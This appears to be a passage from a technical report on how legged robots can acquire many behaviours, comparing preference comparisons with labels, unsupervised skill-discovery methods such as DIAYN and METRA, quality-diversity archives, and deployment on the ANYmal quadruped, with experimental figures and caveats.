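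Mengers and Brock tested this on 100 simulated navigation problems in which the robot had to reach a target, reduce its uncertainty about where the target was and avoid collisions. With priorities that changed along the way, the robot solved all 100. They also tried all six fixed orders of priority. The best solved 94%, by more direct routes, and the worst solved 49%. No fixed order worked everywhere, because which objective should have lower priority depends on where the robot is relative to the obstacle.

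A real robot arm pushing objects across a table succeeded in 49 of 50 trials (98%) when the priorities among its objectives could change, and in 34% when their order was fixed. When Mengers and Brock moved from simulation to the real arm, they added several objectives, including staying within joint limits and avoiding self-collisions, without changing the model of how objects move when pushed.

If this works more widely, a designer could add an objective without rebalancing all the others. But the experiments combined several objectives within one task, not several behaviours in one controller, and none involved a walking robot. The method also handles only conflicts that occur at the same moment, not early mistakes that block a later step. It is a poor fit for strict safety limits, because collision avoidance has no guaranteed priority over the other objectives.

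### Asking people to compare clips

A person who can't write a reward for crouching may still recognise a good crouch. In *preference learning*, the person watches two clips and picks the better one, and a program fits a reward to many such choices. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

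probability of choosing A over B = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two clips. If the program's current reward gives crouch A a total of 2 and crouch B a total of 1, the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. With totals of 4 and 1, the prediction rises to 95%. If the person chooses B, the program adjusts the reward to narrow or reverse the gap. Adding 10 to both totals doesn't change the prediction, which depends only on the difference between them.

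When a robot is learning several behaviours, the question of which clip is better may have no answer. One clip might show a good trot and the other a good crouch. If people choose each half the time, the model gives both the same score and learns nothing about what makes a trot good. The program therefore has to specify a behaviour for each comparison, but many randomly chosen pairs then contain no example of that behaviour.

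### Labels instead of comparisons

In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) ask people to label single clips by naming the behaviour or marking it as irrelevant. The robot generates its own varied behaviours, and a predictor trained on the labels rewards those that people would recognise as one of the wanted types.

Hussonnois and colleagues prove that the chance of a comparison being informative shrinks in proportion to 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of behaviour types, while the chance for a label stays constant. The count includes one type for everything irrelevant. If p is the chance that a random clip is irrelevant, a label is informative with probability 1 − p. For a comparison, the program picks a behaviour and draws two clips. The comparison counts as informative if the first clip shows that behaviour and the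 second doesn't. If all the wanted behaviours are equally common, the chance that a clip shows the chosen one is

q = (1 − p) / (|C| − 1)

and the comparison is informative with probability q(1 − q). If half of all clips are irrelevant, the results are as follows.

| Wanted behaviours | Informative labels | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 10.9% |
| 8 | 50% | 5.9% |
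| 16 | 50% | 3.0% |

The total number of labels still grows in proportion to the number of behaviours, while comparisons grow roughly with the square of the number of behaviours. If each behaviour needs 100 informative answers, going from two behaviours to 16 raises the number of labels from about 400 to about 3,200, or eightfold, and the number of comparisons from about 1,070 to about 53,000, or roughly fiftyfold.

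The proof relies on some strong assumptions. One is that comparing two clips of the same behaviour provides no information, but comparing two crouches is how a person would teach a robot to crouch better. The label "crouch" applies equally to a smooth crouch and a clumsy one. Labels are therefore better for telling behaviours apart, and comparisons are better for improving each one.

The proof also assumes that people see random clips and that p doesn't depend on the number of behaviours. In the experiments, only 15% of random clips were relevant for a simulated quadruped, and 2% for a hopper. Even if the chance stayed constant at 2%, a person would spend most of their time on irrelevant clips. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore used the predictor to select clips that were likely to be relevant, which raised the share above half for every robot. Similar selection might also make comparisons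 more efficient.

In one experiment, a simulated point had to learn from either comparisons or labels to travel to 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 sectors of a round room. With four or more sectors, the behaviours learned from comparisons covered the sectors much less well, while labels gave more even coverage at every number of sectors. In another experiment, four simulated walking and hopping robots were each trained on four wanted behaviours with up to 1,400 labels. After further training on specific tasks, they generally did better than robots trained with comparisons, but the advantage was less clear without that further training.

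In almost all of these tests, a program supplied the labels. It scored each clip with a separate reward for each behaviour, picked the best match, and used that score as the probability of giving the matching label instead of "irrelevant". The experiments therefore relied on the per-behaviour rewards that human labels are supposed to replace. They show that the method can learn from such labels, but not that people can supply them for a walking robot.

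In the only test with real people, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels for the moving point with four sectors, which took about 20 minutes, or three seconds per label. They disagreed with the program's labels 30% of the time, partly because they accepted near misses that the program rejected, but the behaviours learned from the two sets of labels looked similar. They judged each clip from a still picture of the point's path, whereas a trot or a crouch would need a video. At three seconds per answer, the 3,200 labels in the earlier calculation would take 2.7 hours and the 53,000 comparisons would take 44 hours.

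These labels contain little information about safety. A crouch that bangs a knee on the floor is still labelled a crouch, and "irrelevant" covers both harmless and dangerous movements. People can also express preferences about safety, but then the program has to handle users who disagree.

### Which costs grow?

For their six humanoid skills, Hu and colleagues list what they supplied for each one, besides a text prompt.

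| Skill | Source of the motion | Automatic quality checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting | A seated pose recorded from the real robot | 33 |
| Walking to an object | A standing pose | Target in view at the start |
| Side-stepping through a door | Five hand-edited poses | None |
| Crawling | Six poses from phone videos, edited by hand | 21 |
| Crouching | Six poses from phone videos, edited by hand | 21 |
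| Pushing a box | A recording of a person pushing a box | Ranking by gait |

This list grows with every skill, and the recordings also require resources. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot's repertoire can grow only as fast as people can specify new tasks. They built the rest of the system, including the tracking reward, the motor model and the generator that produced 1,000 training rooms, once for all six skills. Adding another room takes only computing time.

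In Joshi and colleagues' benchmark, some tasks needed individual reward tuning, while others share a single reward. To move 50 existing manipulation tasks to a new simulator and a different robot arm, they tuned each task's reward until a robot could learn the task. Their 20 obstacle courses for the Unitree Go1 all use the same reward, for moving towards the next waypoint without wasting energy. The courses require different movements, such as climbing boxes, crossing stepping stones and weaving between poles. The terrain determines which movement earns the reward, so no one has to describe each movement.

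This works only for behaviours that serve the same purpose. A reward for reaching the next waypoint can't teach a robot to stand still while its camera records. Some of the work also moves into planning the order of training. The robot first had to learn to walk on flat ground, and on the harder courses Joshi and colleagues started it on easy terrain and let it advance after it completed 80% of a course.

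Some safety terms are shared between skills. Hu and colleagues penalise jerky actions, slipping feet and joints near their limits in all six skills. Deep crouches and sitting created a new hazard because the knees can feed so much power back into the electronics that the motors' overcurrent protection trips. Hu and colleagues added a penalty for knee braking above 150 watts and now apply it to every skill.

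Contact is harder to handle with a shared term. The same reward subtracts 0.1 for each body part, other than the hands and feet, that touches something with more than 1 newton of force. As written, this penalises the pelvis for resting on a chair and the knees for touching the floor during a crawl. The penalty is small compared with the six tracking terms, so the robot can sit and crawl anyway. But a strict limit on contact would need a separate list of permitted contacts for each behaviour.

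Switches between behaviours cause further failures. In simulation, Hu and colleagues' robot went through a door and then walked to an object in 71% of attempts. The success rates of the two steps would predict 89% if the steps were independent. The real robot completed a sequence of crouching under a table, walking to a box and pushing it in 5 of 10 trials. In three of the five failures, the robot came out of the crouch with its head turned away from the box and never found it.

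A robot with six skills can switch from one to another in 30 ways, but an expert may not have to work on each switch. Hu and colleagues suggest adding basic recovery behaviours, such as turning on the spot to search. Turning to search could fix every switch that fails because the robot can't see its target, but not those that fail because it loses its balance.

None of these studies reports how expert time changes as the number of behaviours grows. Hu and colleagues report that generating the training data took 48 hours on 250 graphics processors, but not how long people spent editing poses and writing checks. Joshi and colleagues don't say how long it took to tune the 50 rewards. The only human time reported is the 20 minutes that Hussonnois and colleagues spent labelling paths in a simulated room. To measure the change, a team would have to log its hours for the first, fifth and tenth behaviour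 on the same robot, including time spent on safety tests and on repairing older behaviours disrupted by new ones.

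## Can a robot learn to tell its own behaviours apart?

The methods in the last section all needed someone to describe each behaviour with a reward, a pose, a recording or a label. In *unsupervised skill discovery*, the robot develops its own behaviours, and training rewards it for making them different from one another. People choose the number of behaviours and how to measure their differences, and that measure largely determines which behaviours appear.

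### An observer that guesses the code

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used method known as DIAYN. Before each attempt, the program draws a skill code z at random, say a number from 1 to 8. The policy receives this code as an extra input throughout the attempt. A second network, the *discriminator*, receives the states the robot visits but not the code, and estimates how likely each code is. The policy's reward is high when the discriminator gives the correct code a high probability.

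At first the codes don't correspond to any particular behaviour. But if the robot leans left slightly more often under code 3, the discriminator learns to associate leaning left with code 3. The policy then gets more reward for leaning left under that code, so it leans further. The two networks have compatible training objectives, which avoids many of the instabilities that arise when networks are trained against each other.

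The discriminator receives states rather than actions because some actions have no visible effect. An arm can grip a cup harder without moving it, and a discriminator that received actions could treat two grip forces as two behaviours. The program also keeps all codes equally likely throughout training. An earlier method learned how often to draw each code, but it drew the most distinctive ones more and more often and soon practised only a handful.

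### From mutual information to a reward

The reward comes from *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the states S and the code Z, it is

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the code before anyone has watched the robot, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing a state. Uncertainty here means entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability, so

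I(S; Z) = E[log p(z | s)] − E[log p(z)]

The program sets p(z) itself. But p(z | s), the true probability of a code given a state, depends on everything the policy might do under every code, which is too much to calculate. DIAYN uses the discriminator's estimate q(z | s) instead. This substitution can only lower the average, because no estimate scores better on average than the true probabilities. Therefore

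I(S; Z) ≥ E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

Training the policy to increase the right-hand side pushes up a lower limit on the mutual information, and training the discriminator brings that limit closer to the true value. The expression in brackets becomes the reward at each step:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

The reward includes the term log p(z) even though the robot cannot change it. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so without this term the robot could collect only penalties and would maximise its reward by ending the attempt at once. We saw the same problem with walking robots whose effort penalties were too large. With the term included, the reward is positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance.

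Eysenbach and colleagues add a bonus for acting randomly within each skill. A robot that acts randomly near another skill's states will sometimes enter them, causing the discriminator to confuse the two skills' codes. The bonus therefore pushes the skills towards states that are farther apart.

### How little difference is enough

With eight equally likely codes, log p(z) is log(1/8), or −2.08.

| Probability the discriminator gives the correct code | Reward per step |
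|---|---|
| 12.5% (chance) | 0 |
| 50% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 1.97 |
| 99% | 2.07 |
| 100% | 2.08 |

Once the discriminator is 90% sure, the robot already earns 95% of the maximum. Making the behaviours more different gains it almost nothing.

Behaviours can differ very little and still earn nearly the maximum reward. Suppose the robot stands at eight body heights, 1 centimetre apart, and its height varies around each with a standard deviation of 0.2 centimetres. A well-trained discriminator rarely confuses neighbouring heights, so the average reward is about 2.05. Running across the room in eight different directions is much harder to learn, but the robot can't earn more than 2.08 for it, which is only about 1% more.

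Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that skills can be told apart by slight differences in states, and they meant the bonus for randomness to counter this. Their simulated robots did learn some large movements. A half-cheetah, a flat runner with one front and one back leg, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot, the ant, learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. But later work found that the problem persists. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes a well-known limitation: a robot can fully satisfy such objectives with minimal differences between its skills.

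### Measuring difference in steps

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) changes the objective so that behaviours have to be far apart. It measures the distance between two states in time, as the smallest number of steps the robot needs to get from one to the other. This works even when the robot's only input is a camera image, because a shadow can change many pixels without changing the number of steps between two scenes.

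A network φ places every state on a map, usually with two to four dimensions, and the skill code z is a direction on that map. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

subject to the constraint

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart

The dot product measures how far the robot has moved in the direction z. If z points east on the map, a full step east earns 1, a step north earns 0 and a step west costs 1. Over a whole attempt the intermediate positions cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, which leaves

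(φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · z

The reward depends only on where the robot starts and ends. The constraint keeps the reward for small changes low. If the robot can switch between any two of the eight body heights within 5 steps, those states are at most 5 apart on the map, so changing height earns a reward of at most 5. Running for 200 steps to somewhere it couldn't have reached sooner can earn up to 200. With DIAYN, these two behaviours earned almost the same reward.

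Training adjusts both the policy and the map, stretching the map as far as the constraint allows. Because the map has few dimensions, it can represent only the differences between states that take longest to cross. For a legged robot, these are usually differences in its position on the floor, while the exact angle of a knee has little effect. Park, Rybkin and Levine compare this to principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises data by the directions in which they vary most, and prove that a simplified version of METRA is equivalent to it.

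The METRA paper compares its method with 11 earlier ones on five simulated robots and tasks. METRA was the only method that learned varied ways of moving a quadruped and a humanoid around from 64-by-64-pixel camera images alone. The experimenters coloured the floor so that the robots could work out where they were. Methods that only look for new states did badly even on a simulated ant with ordinary sensor readings, because they could keep finding new combinations of joint angles without travelling far.

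### What the distance objective misses

METRA favours behaviours that go far and fast. A robot that marches on the spot ends where it began and gets no reward, and *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* reports that the reward also falls to zero for repetitive movements in general. A robot that trots across the room is rewarded for the distance it covers, so a different gait that covers the same distance gets the same reward. The preference for travel isn't absolute, since METRA also learned a backflip and a static pose when it used a small set of separate codes.

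Distances on the map are also the same in both directions, though the number of steps between two states often depends on the direction. If a robot can knock over a tower in 10 steps but needs 500 to rebuild it, the two states can be at most 10 apart on the map. The objective therefore undervalues changes that are hard to make but easy to undo.

In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) found in experiments on a quadruped that METRA works best for unbounded quantities, such as position on the floor, and DIAYN for bounded ones, such as the body's tilt. They therefore use both and let the user decide which part of the robot's state each method applies to.

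It is also unclear whether measuring distance in steps explains METRA's success. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that mutual information can account for most of it. In their analysis, METRA's map is close to one that maximises a lower limit on mutual information, and its reward for the policy is mutual information plus a bonus for exploring. They used this analysis to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which performed comparably to METRA on six simulated tasks. If they are right, DIAYN's weakness was a lack of pressure to explore rather than its use of mutual information. Under either explanation, making behaviours distinguishable was not enough, and training also had to push them further apart.

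### Discovering rhythms

Most of the behaviours in this report's running example differ in how the robot moves rather than where it goes. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by rewarding movements that repeat at a chosen rate. The skill code is a whole number L, and the robot should return to the same state every 2L steps.

Their network places states on a circle of diameter L. During training, it moves states that are L steps apart towards opposite sides of the circle, and limits the distance between consecutive states to

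L × sin(π / 2L)

The ideal step length is the side of a regular polygon with 2L corners on the circle. The policy's reward is exp(−κΔ²), where Δ is the difference between the robot's step on the map and this ideal length, and κ sets how strict the reward is. The ideal step is 1.56 for L = 10 and 1.57 for L = 20, so the robot moves around both circles at almost the same speed but takes twice as long to go around the larger one. With L = 20, the simulated ant completed about five cycles in 200 steps, as intended.

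The program starts with a range of L and widens it at either end when the policy does well there. It narrows the range again when the policy does badly, so nobody has to know in advance which rhythms a robot can manage.

To test whether the rhythms were useful, Park, Cho and colleagues froze the learned policy and trained a second policy to choose L from moment to moment. On a course with irregularly spaced hurdles, the half-cheetah scored 3.8, compared with 1.9 for METRA. A two-legged walker scored 5.4, compared with 4.1 for the best of the four other methods. On ground with changing friction, the half-cheetah scored 43.4 against METRA's 30.1, but this lead is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. The experiments weren't fully unsupervised, because the circular reward doesn't reward travel and the researchers therefore added a reward for speed to all the methods.

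They also combined the circular reward with METRA's, which removed the need for the speed reward. The resulting policy takes direction and rhythm as separate inputs, much like a walking controller with commands for direction and stepping frequency, but nobody wrote a reward for either. Neither input controls which gait the robot uses, because a trot and a bound can have the same rhythm and L doesn't distinguish between them.

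### Learning from less practice

Skill discovery can require a lot of practice, partly because training reuses stored attempts, and the codes attached to them go out of date. A code that sends the robot north early in training might send it east thousands of attempts later, but the stored attempts still link that code to going north.

*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) presents a solution called GenDa. It replaces the old code with the direction the robot moved on the current map. If an attempt runs from (0, 0) to (3, 4) on that map, its new code is (0.6, 0.8), whatever code the robot originally received. This resembles the hindsight relabelling used for goals. With relabelling, the map could shrink until all attempts point the same way and every label fits, so GenDa adds a term that spreads the new codes over all directions.

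GenDa also addresses a problem that makes the skills harder to reuse. METRA's policy receives the robot's absolute position, and in training the robot always started from the same place. When Park, Oh and colleagues started a humanoid elsewhere, the same code produced a different path. GenDa removes the information that the map already contains, mainly position, from the policy's input, so the policy has to rely on the robot's body and the code.

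They tested the skills by training a second policy to choose codes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. The table gives average success rates over four training runs.

| Simulated robot and task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 1% | 0% | 41% |
| Quadruped, usual start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
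| Quadruped, random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Dog, random start | 0% | 0% | 53% |

METRA did as well as GenDa on the quadruped from the usual start but almost always failed from random starts, so its good results depended on conditions that a working robot wouldn't have. Neither of the older methods learned useful skills for the dog, a complex model with 38 control signals.

These results used 10 million steps of practice. With only 2 million, GenDa reached 73% on the humanoid's usual start, 77% on random starts and 14% on the hard maze, still ahead of both other methods. At 50 steps a second, 2 million steps take about 11 hours and 10 million take about 56. A physical robot could feasibly practise for 11 hours, although a humanoid would spend much of that time falling. GenDa also keeps METRA's bias towards large movements, which makes precise manipulation hard to learn, according to Park,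 Oh and colleagues.

### Archives of different solutions

Quality-diversity algorithms instead build an *archive* of many separate policies, keeping the best one found for each type of behaviour. The user supplies a *fitness* function, which scores performance much as a reward does, and a *behaviour descriptor*, a short list of numbers that defines how behaviours may differ.

For a two-legged robot, the descriptor might be the share of time each foot spends on the ground. If we divide each share into ten ranges, the archive is a grid of 100 cells. Walking falls in one cell, hopping on the left leg in another and shuffling with both feet down in a third. MAP-Elites, a standard algorithm of this type, repeatedly picks a policy from the archive, copies it with small random changes and runs the copy. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a worse policy, the algorithm stores the copy there.

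A slow hop can survive alongside a fast walk because the two don't compete. Later copies may turn the slow hop into a fast one, or into something nobody expected. But every extra number in the descriptor multiplies the size of the grid. With ten ranges each, two numbers give 100 cells and six give a million, so designers use only a few numbers.

The choice of descriptor determines which behaviours an archive treats as different. An archive based on foot contact puts an upright walk and a crouched walk in the same cell and keeps only the one that scores higher. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) gives a similar example in which the descriptor is the final position of an object that the robot pushes. The algorithm then searches for different end points but not for different routes to them.

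Choosing a descriptor can take as much thought as writing a reward. Morel, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Acquisition of a Repertoire of Diverse Grasping Trajectories*, used four descriptors to find ways of picking up a mug. The search always used the mug's final position. It used the gripper's angle halfway through the movement only if the gripper touched the mug, and the gripper's position and angle at first touch only if the grasp succeeded. These rules led the search from moving the mug to grasping it in different ways. It found an average of 13,148 grasps per run with one simulated robot and between 3,000 and 4,000 with each of two others. MAP-Elites generally failed with the same four descriptors joined into one long descriptor.

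### Learning the descriptor

Grillotti and Cully's method, AURORA, replaces the hand-made descriptor with a learned one. A network compresses the robot's sensor data, such as a camera image or an object's path, into a few numbers that serve as the descriptor. As the archive fills with new behaviours, the program retrains the network on them and recalculates every descriptor. In three simulated tasks, AURORA performed about as well as algorithms with hand-made descriptors, and its behaviours varied in more ways. But as with compressed goal images, the numbers may not capture what matters about the behaviour.

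*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) instead starts from how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. In a fully observed world, two policies that behave differently always differ in these frequencies. AutoQD passes each visited combination through many random cosine functions and averages the results, which gives every policy a position in a space with many dimensions. Policies that behave alike are close together in this space. AutoQD then finds the few directions in which the archive's policies vary most, giving more weight to better policies, and uses those directions as the descriptor.

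This method was compared with others on six simulated tasks. Each score in the table is the sum of the returns of a method's policies, in tens of thousands, after the policies are sorted into an archive using hand-made descriptors.

| Task | AutoQD | Hand-made descriptors | AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 5.6 |
| Half-cheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
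| Walker | 18.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| Two-legged robot on uneven ground | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The measure should favour the hand-made descriptors, because that version of the algorithm was designed to fill this same archive. AutoQD still scored higher on every task. On another measure, which combines variety with average quality, it scored lower than hand-made descriptors on the walker and lower than both alternatives on the half-cheetah. Many of its half-cheetahs slid slowly forward with tiny joint movements, a new behaviour but not a very useful one. Its walkers varied mainly in their foot movements, and the method missed gaits that lift the whole leg.

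*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, 2026) offers an explanation for why an expert's descriptor would do worse on the expert's own measure. Experts tend to pick descriptors that capture the differences they care about, such as where the gripper first touches a mug. Most random movements never touch the mug, so the archive stays nearly empty and the search has little to build on. With a cruder descriptor, such as where the gripper starts, the archive fills quickly and the search has many more movements to build on.

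In this method, a language model proposes four moments in a movement and four quantities to measure, and the program combines them into 16 descriptors, each with its own grid. The model also writes a test for success and three fitness functions, and the program keeps the function that produces the most successes in a short trial. The table shows how many different solutions each approach found, counted using an expert's descriptor.

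| Simulated task | One descriptor by an expert | One by a language model | Sixteen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 5.8 | 140.5 | 375.5 |
| Open a drawer | 113.2 | 97.0 | 334.4 |
| Turn on a tap | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Slide a mug | 109.8 | 137.6 | 140.6 |

The results suggest that several rough descriptors work better than one careful choice, at least in a short search. They don't show that language models choose better descriptors than experts, because Garrabé and colleagues didn't test 16 descriptors written by an expert. The researchers also expect the expert's single descriptor to catch up in longer runs. The movements were also very simple. The gripper started near the object, closed and moved in a straight line. People had designed that template and the list of quantities the model could choose from.

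Quality-diversity still needs a fitness function when the descriptor is learned, so someone or something has to define the task. It is therefore best suited to finding many ways of doing one thing, such as walking with different gaits. If fitness is forward speed, a robot that stands still scores poorly however steady it is.

### Is a different behaviour a useful one?

The main objection to all of these methods is that most differences are useless. A quadruped with twelve joints, each limited to only three positions, has 531,441 postures, few of which serve any purpose. Most randomly chosen clips in the labelling experiments by Hussonnois and colleagues were also irrelevant.

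Researchers often deal with this by limiting how skills can differ. Eysenbach and colleagues improved their ant robot's navigation by giving the discriminator only the position of the robot's centre of mass, so skills had to differ in where the robot went. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) notes that skill-discovery methods often rely on a choice of this kind. Like a hand-made descriptor, it leaves an expert to decide which differences count. *COLLIE* (2026) describes a growing group of methods that use prior knowledge or human feedback to avoid unnecessary exploration.

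Supporters reply that a repertoire doesn't have to be useful in itself if it makes later learning faster. Good evidence from simulation supports this. When Eysenbach and colleagues took the best skill for a task and continued training it with the task's reward, the half-cheetah, hopper and ant all learned faster than from scratch. A second policy that chose among the skills also learned to get the half-cheetah over hurdles and to take the ant through five waypoints in order, two tasks on which several standard algorithms did poorly.

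The comparison with training from scratch left out the practice used to discover the skills. As an invented example, suppose discovery takes 10 million steps and cuts each later task from 2 million steps to 500,000. Discovery would then reduce total practice only if the robot learned at least seven tasks. It isn't worthwhile for a robot that needs one gait, but it could be for one that needs many behaviours, especially as it uses computing time rather than an expert's time.

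More importantly, experts may be able to write simpler rewards for later tasks. GenDa's humanoid learned to cross a maze from a sparse reward, given only at the goal. A robot that can already walk in any direction will sometimes reach the goal by chance, so experts don't have to write reward terms that guide it there, though they still have to define success for each task.

A repertoire can also give a robot alternatives when conditions change. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis changed the friction and the robot's mass in the task on uneven ground. AutoQD's best policy coped better overall than the best policy from any of the five other methods, though its lead over AURORA on friction was only about 9%. A deployed robot would still need a way to find a suitable policy in the archive. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) reports that a repertoire learned directly on physical robots helped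 them adapt to damage.

None of this helps if the robot hasn't learned the behaviour someone wants. Eysenbach and colleagues gave DIAYN four recorded movements of the half-cheetah and had the discriminator pick the skill that best matched each one. The chosen skills reproduced the recordings of it standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but none reproduced the handstand. Without such a recording, a person may have to watch the skills to work out which code produces which behaviour. METRA makes this easier for travel, because the direction on the map from the robot's current state to a goal is the code to use, but there is no equivalent shortcut for making the robot crouch.

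The basic rewards of DIAYN and METRA also do not penalise harm. A discriminator can recognise a fall as easily as a crouch, so a fall gets as much reward, and DIAYN's half-cheetah learned to fall over. Preventing such behaviours takes extra reward terms or limits, which someone has to choose.

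## Do self-discovered behaviours work on real robots?

Most skill-discovery results come from simulation, where falls can't damage a robot. A few teams have put discovered behaviours on legged machines, either by training in simulation and copying the policy to the robot or by letting the robot practise in the laboratory. To make this work, they added rewards, limits and other design elements that DIAYN and METRA don't include.

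### Dividing the robot's state

*Divide, Discover, Deploy* gives the fullest account of the first route. Cathomen and colleagues trained ANYmal-D, a quadruped with twelve motorised joints, and divided its body state into position, velocity, turning rate, height, and roll and pitch. Each experiment used some of these parts, and each part had its own skill code and discovery method, so an operator can set the codes separately and combine them. On the real robot, the operator made ANYmal walk while pitching its body and turn while ducking, with no further training after simulation.

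Cathomen and colleagues compared ways of assigning METRA and DIAYN by measuring how widely each policy's skills varied in position and turning rate. With METRA on both, the scores were 8.8 for position and 0.3 for turning. With DIAYN on both, they were 1.4 and 1.8. With METRA on position and DIAYN on turning, they were 8.8 and 1.0, so the mixture produced variety in both, though less in turning than DIAYN alone.

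METRA also needed a change before it suited a real machine, because its reward favours moving as fast as possible. Cathomen and colleagues start training with that reward and gradually switch to

r = 1 / (1 + 10 × ‖step on the map − z‖²)

The length of z now sets the speed. If z specifies a step of 0.5, a step of that length in the right direction earns a reward of 1, while a step of 1 earns 0.29. The new reward gives too weak a signal at first, so training begins switching to it only once the robot roughly follows the direction of z.

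Cathomen and colleagues also fixed a problem with switching between behaviours by drawing new codes during each practice attempt. When they kept one code for the whole attempt, as most discovery methods do, the trained robot often carried on with its first behaviour after the code had changed. They suspect that the policy was inferring the behaviour from the robot's own state. A robot that is already crouching, and earning reward for it, gains nothing by responding to the code. Testing each behaviour separately could miss this fault, because it appears only when the code changes.

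### A hand-written safety signal

The total reward has three kinds of terms:

reward = λ₁ × discovery reward₁ + λ₂ × discovery reward₂ + … + λ_style × style reward + penalties

The style reward encourages the robot to stand quietly. It has seven terms, including a body height of 0.55 metres, a level body, low effort, and no contact by the thighs, shanks or main body. The eight penalties apply equally to every skill. They cover torque, smoothness and joint limits, with a penalty of 5,000 for turning upside down. The weights λ are inputs to the policy, so an operator can change the priorities while the robot is running.

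To test the style reward, Cathomen and colleagues trained five simulated policies with it and five with its weight set to zero. The table gives the percentage of time steps with forbidden contact.

| Body part | Without style reward | With style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thigh | 4.04 ± 0.06 | 0.03 ± 0.00 |
| Shank | 0.75 ± 0.23 | 0.12 ± 0.07 |
| Main body | 0.46 ± 0.37 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

Thigh contact fell from about one step in 25 to one in 3,300, and the skills became easier to tell apart even as the robot became safer. But contact fell because somebody had written a penalty for it. The style reward includes an explicit contact penalty with a weight of 30, and the general penalties include none.

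That protection also depends on λ_style. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so raising one weight lowers the others. With two discovery rewards and equal weights, λ_style is 0.58. If an operator raises the weight for position to 0.99 and keeps the other two equal, λ_style drops to 0.1, and the contact penalty counts for about a sixth as much. The published contact rates don't show how often the robot hits things at such settings. A limit that must hold in every behaviour would be safer among the terms an operator can't turn down.

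### Using the skills to reach a goal

Cathomen and colleagues then tested whether the skills were useful. In simulation, a second policy learned to choose skill codes that took the robot over rough ground to points up to 15 metres away within 30 seconds. For comparison, they trained the same kind of policy to steer a hand-tuned walking controller of the type developed by Rudin and colleagues, and another policy to control the joints directly.

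| What the steering policy controlled | Share of runs that reached the goal | Share that ended in a body collision | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned walking controller | 0.871 ± 0.427 | 0.052 ± 0.031 | 1.66 ± 0.65 |
| Skills from METRA and DIAYN | 0.797 ± 0.424 | 0.012 ± 0.014 | 1.33 ± 0.27 |
| Skills from METRA alone | 0.300 ± 0.234 | 0.378 ± 0.532 | 4.68 ± 2.78 |
| Skills from DIAYN alone | 0.034 ± 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 7.50 ± 0.26 |
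| Joints directly | 0.004 ± 0.000 | 0.996 ± 0.106 | 11.00 ± 0.12 |

The learned skills had a success rate close to the hand-tuned controller's, but the spread in each rate is more than five times the gap between them, so the experiment can't establish which is better. The position errors vary less. They were about the same for the mixed skills and the hand-tuned controller, and much higher for METRA alone. The METRA and DIAYN versions had the same style reward and penalties, so the difference comes from how the state was divided and which method handled each part.

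Every steering policy in the table learned from a navigation reward. The discovered skills replaced the reward for walking, but people still had to specify the task.

### Boxes, walls and feet

The same method failed when the robot had to interact with objects. Cathomen and colleagues put a 10-kilogram box on flat ground and added the box's position and orientation to the parts of the state that skills should vary. The robot rarely touched the box, so it had almost nothing to learn from. A bonus for unfamiliar states didn't help, because it faded before the robot had learned how the box behaved. A bonus based on disagreement between several value estimates stayed high but led to aimless movement.

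They then froze a policy that could already move around and trained a second policy to choose its codes, with METRA rewarding changes in the box's position. This robot did learn to move the box, but by running into it hard. The frozen policy had never been trained with a box and had no gentler way to push one, and METRA rewarded moving the box far regardless of how the robot did it.

Obstacles caused a similar problem. In rooms with randomly placed obstacles, the second policy explored widely but didn't learn to avoid collisions, even though it received a scan of the distances around it. Cathomen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any reward for avoiding obstacles. The robot did keep its thighs off the ground, because a person had written a penalty for that contact.

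Mirroring, a shortcut meant to help discovery, caused another failure. ANYmal is symmetrical from left to right and from front to back, so the training program added mirrored copies of every movement. This made turning more even in both directions but didn't speed up learning. When the researchers asked for skills that varied the position of each foot, mirroring prevented the robot from lifting one foot at a time. Without mirroring, it learned to lift one foot but not the other three.

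### A hundred ways to stand still

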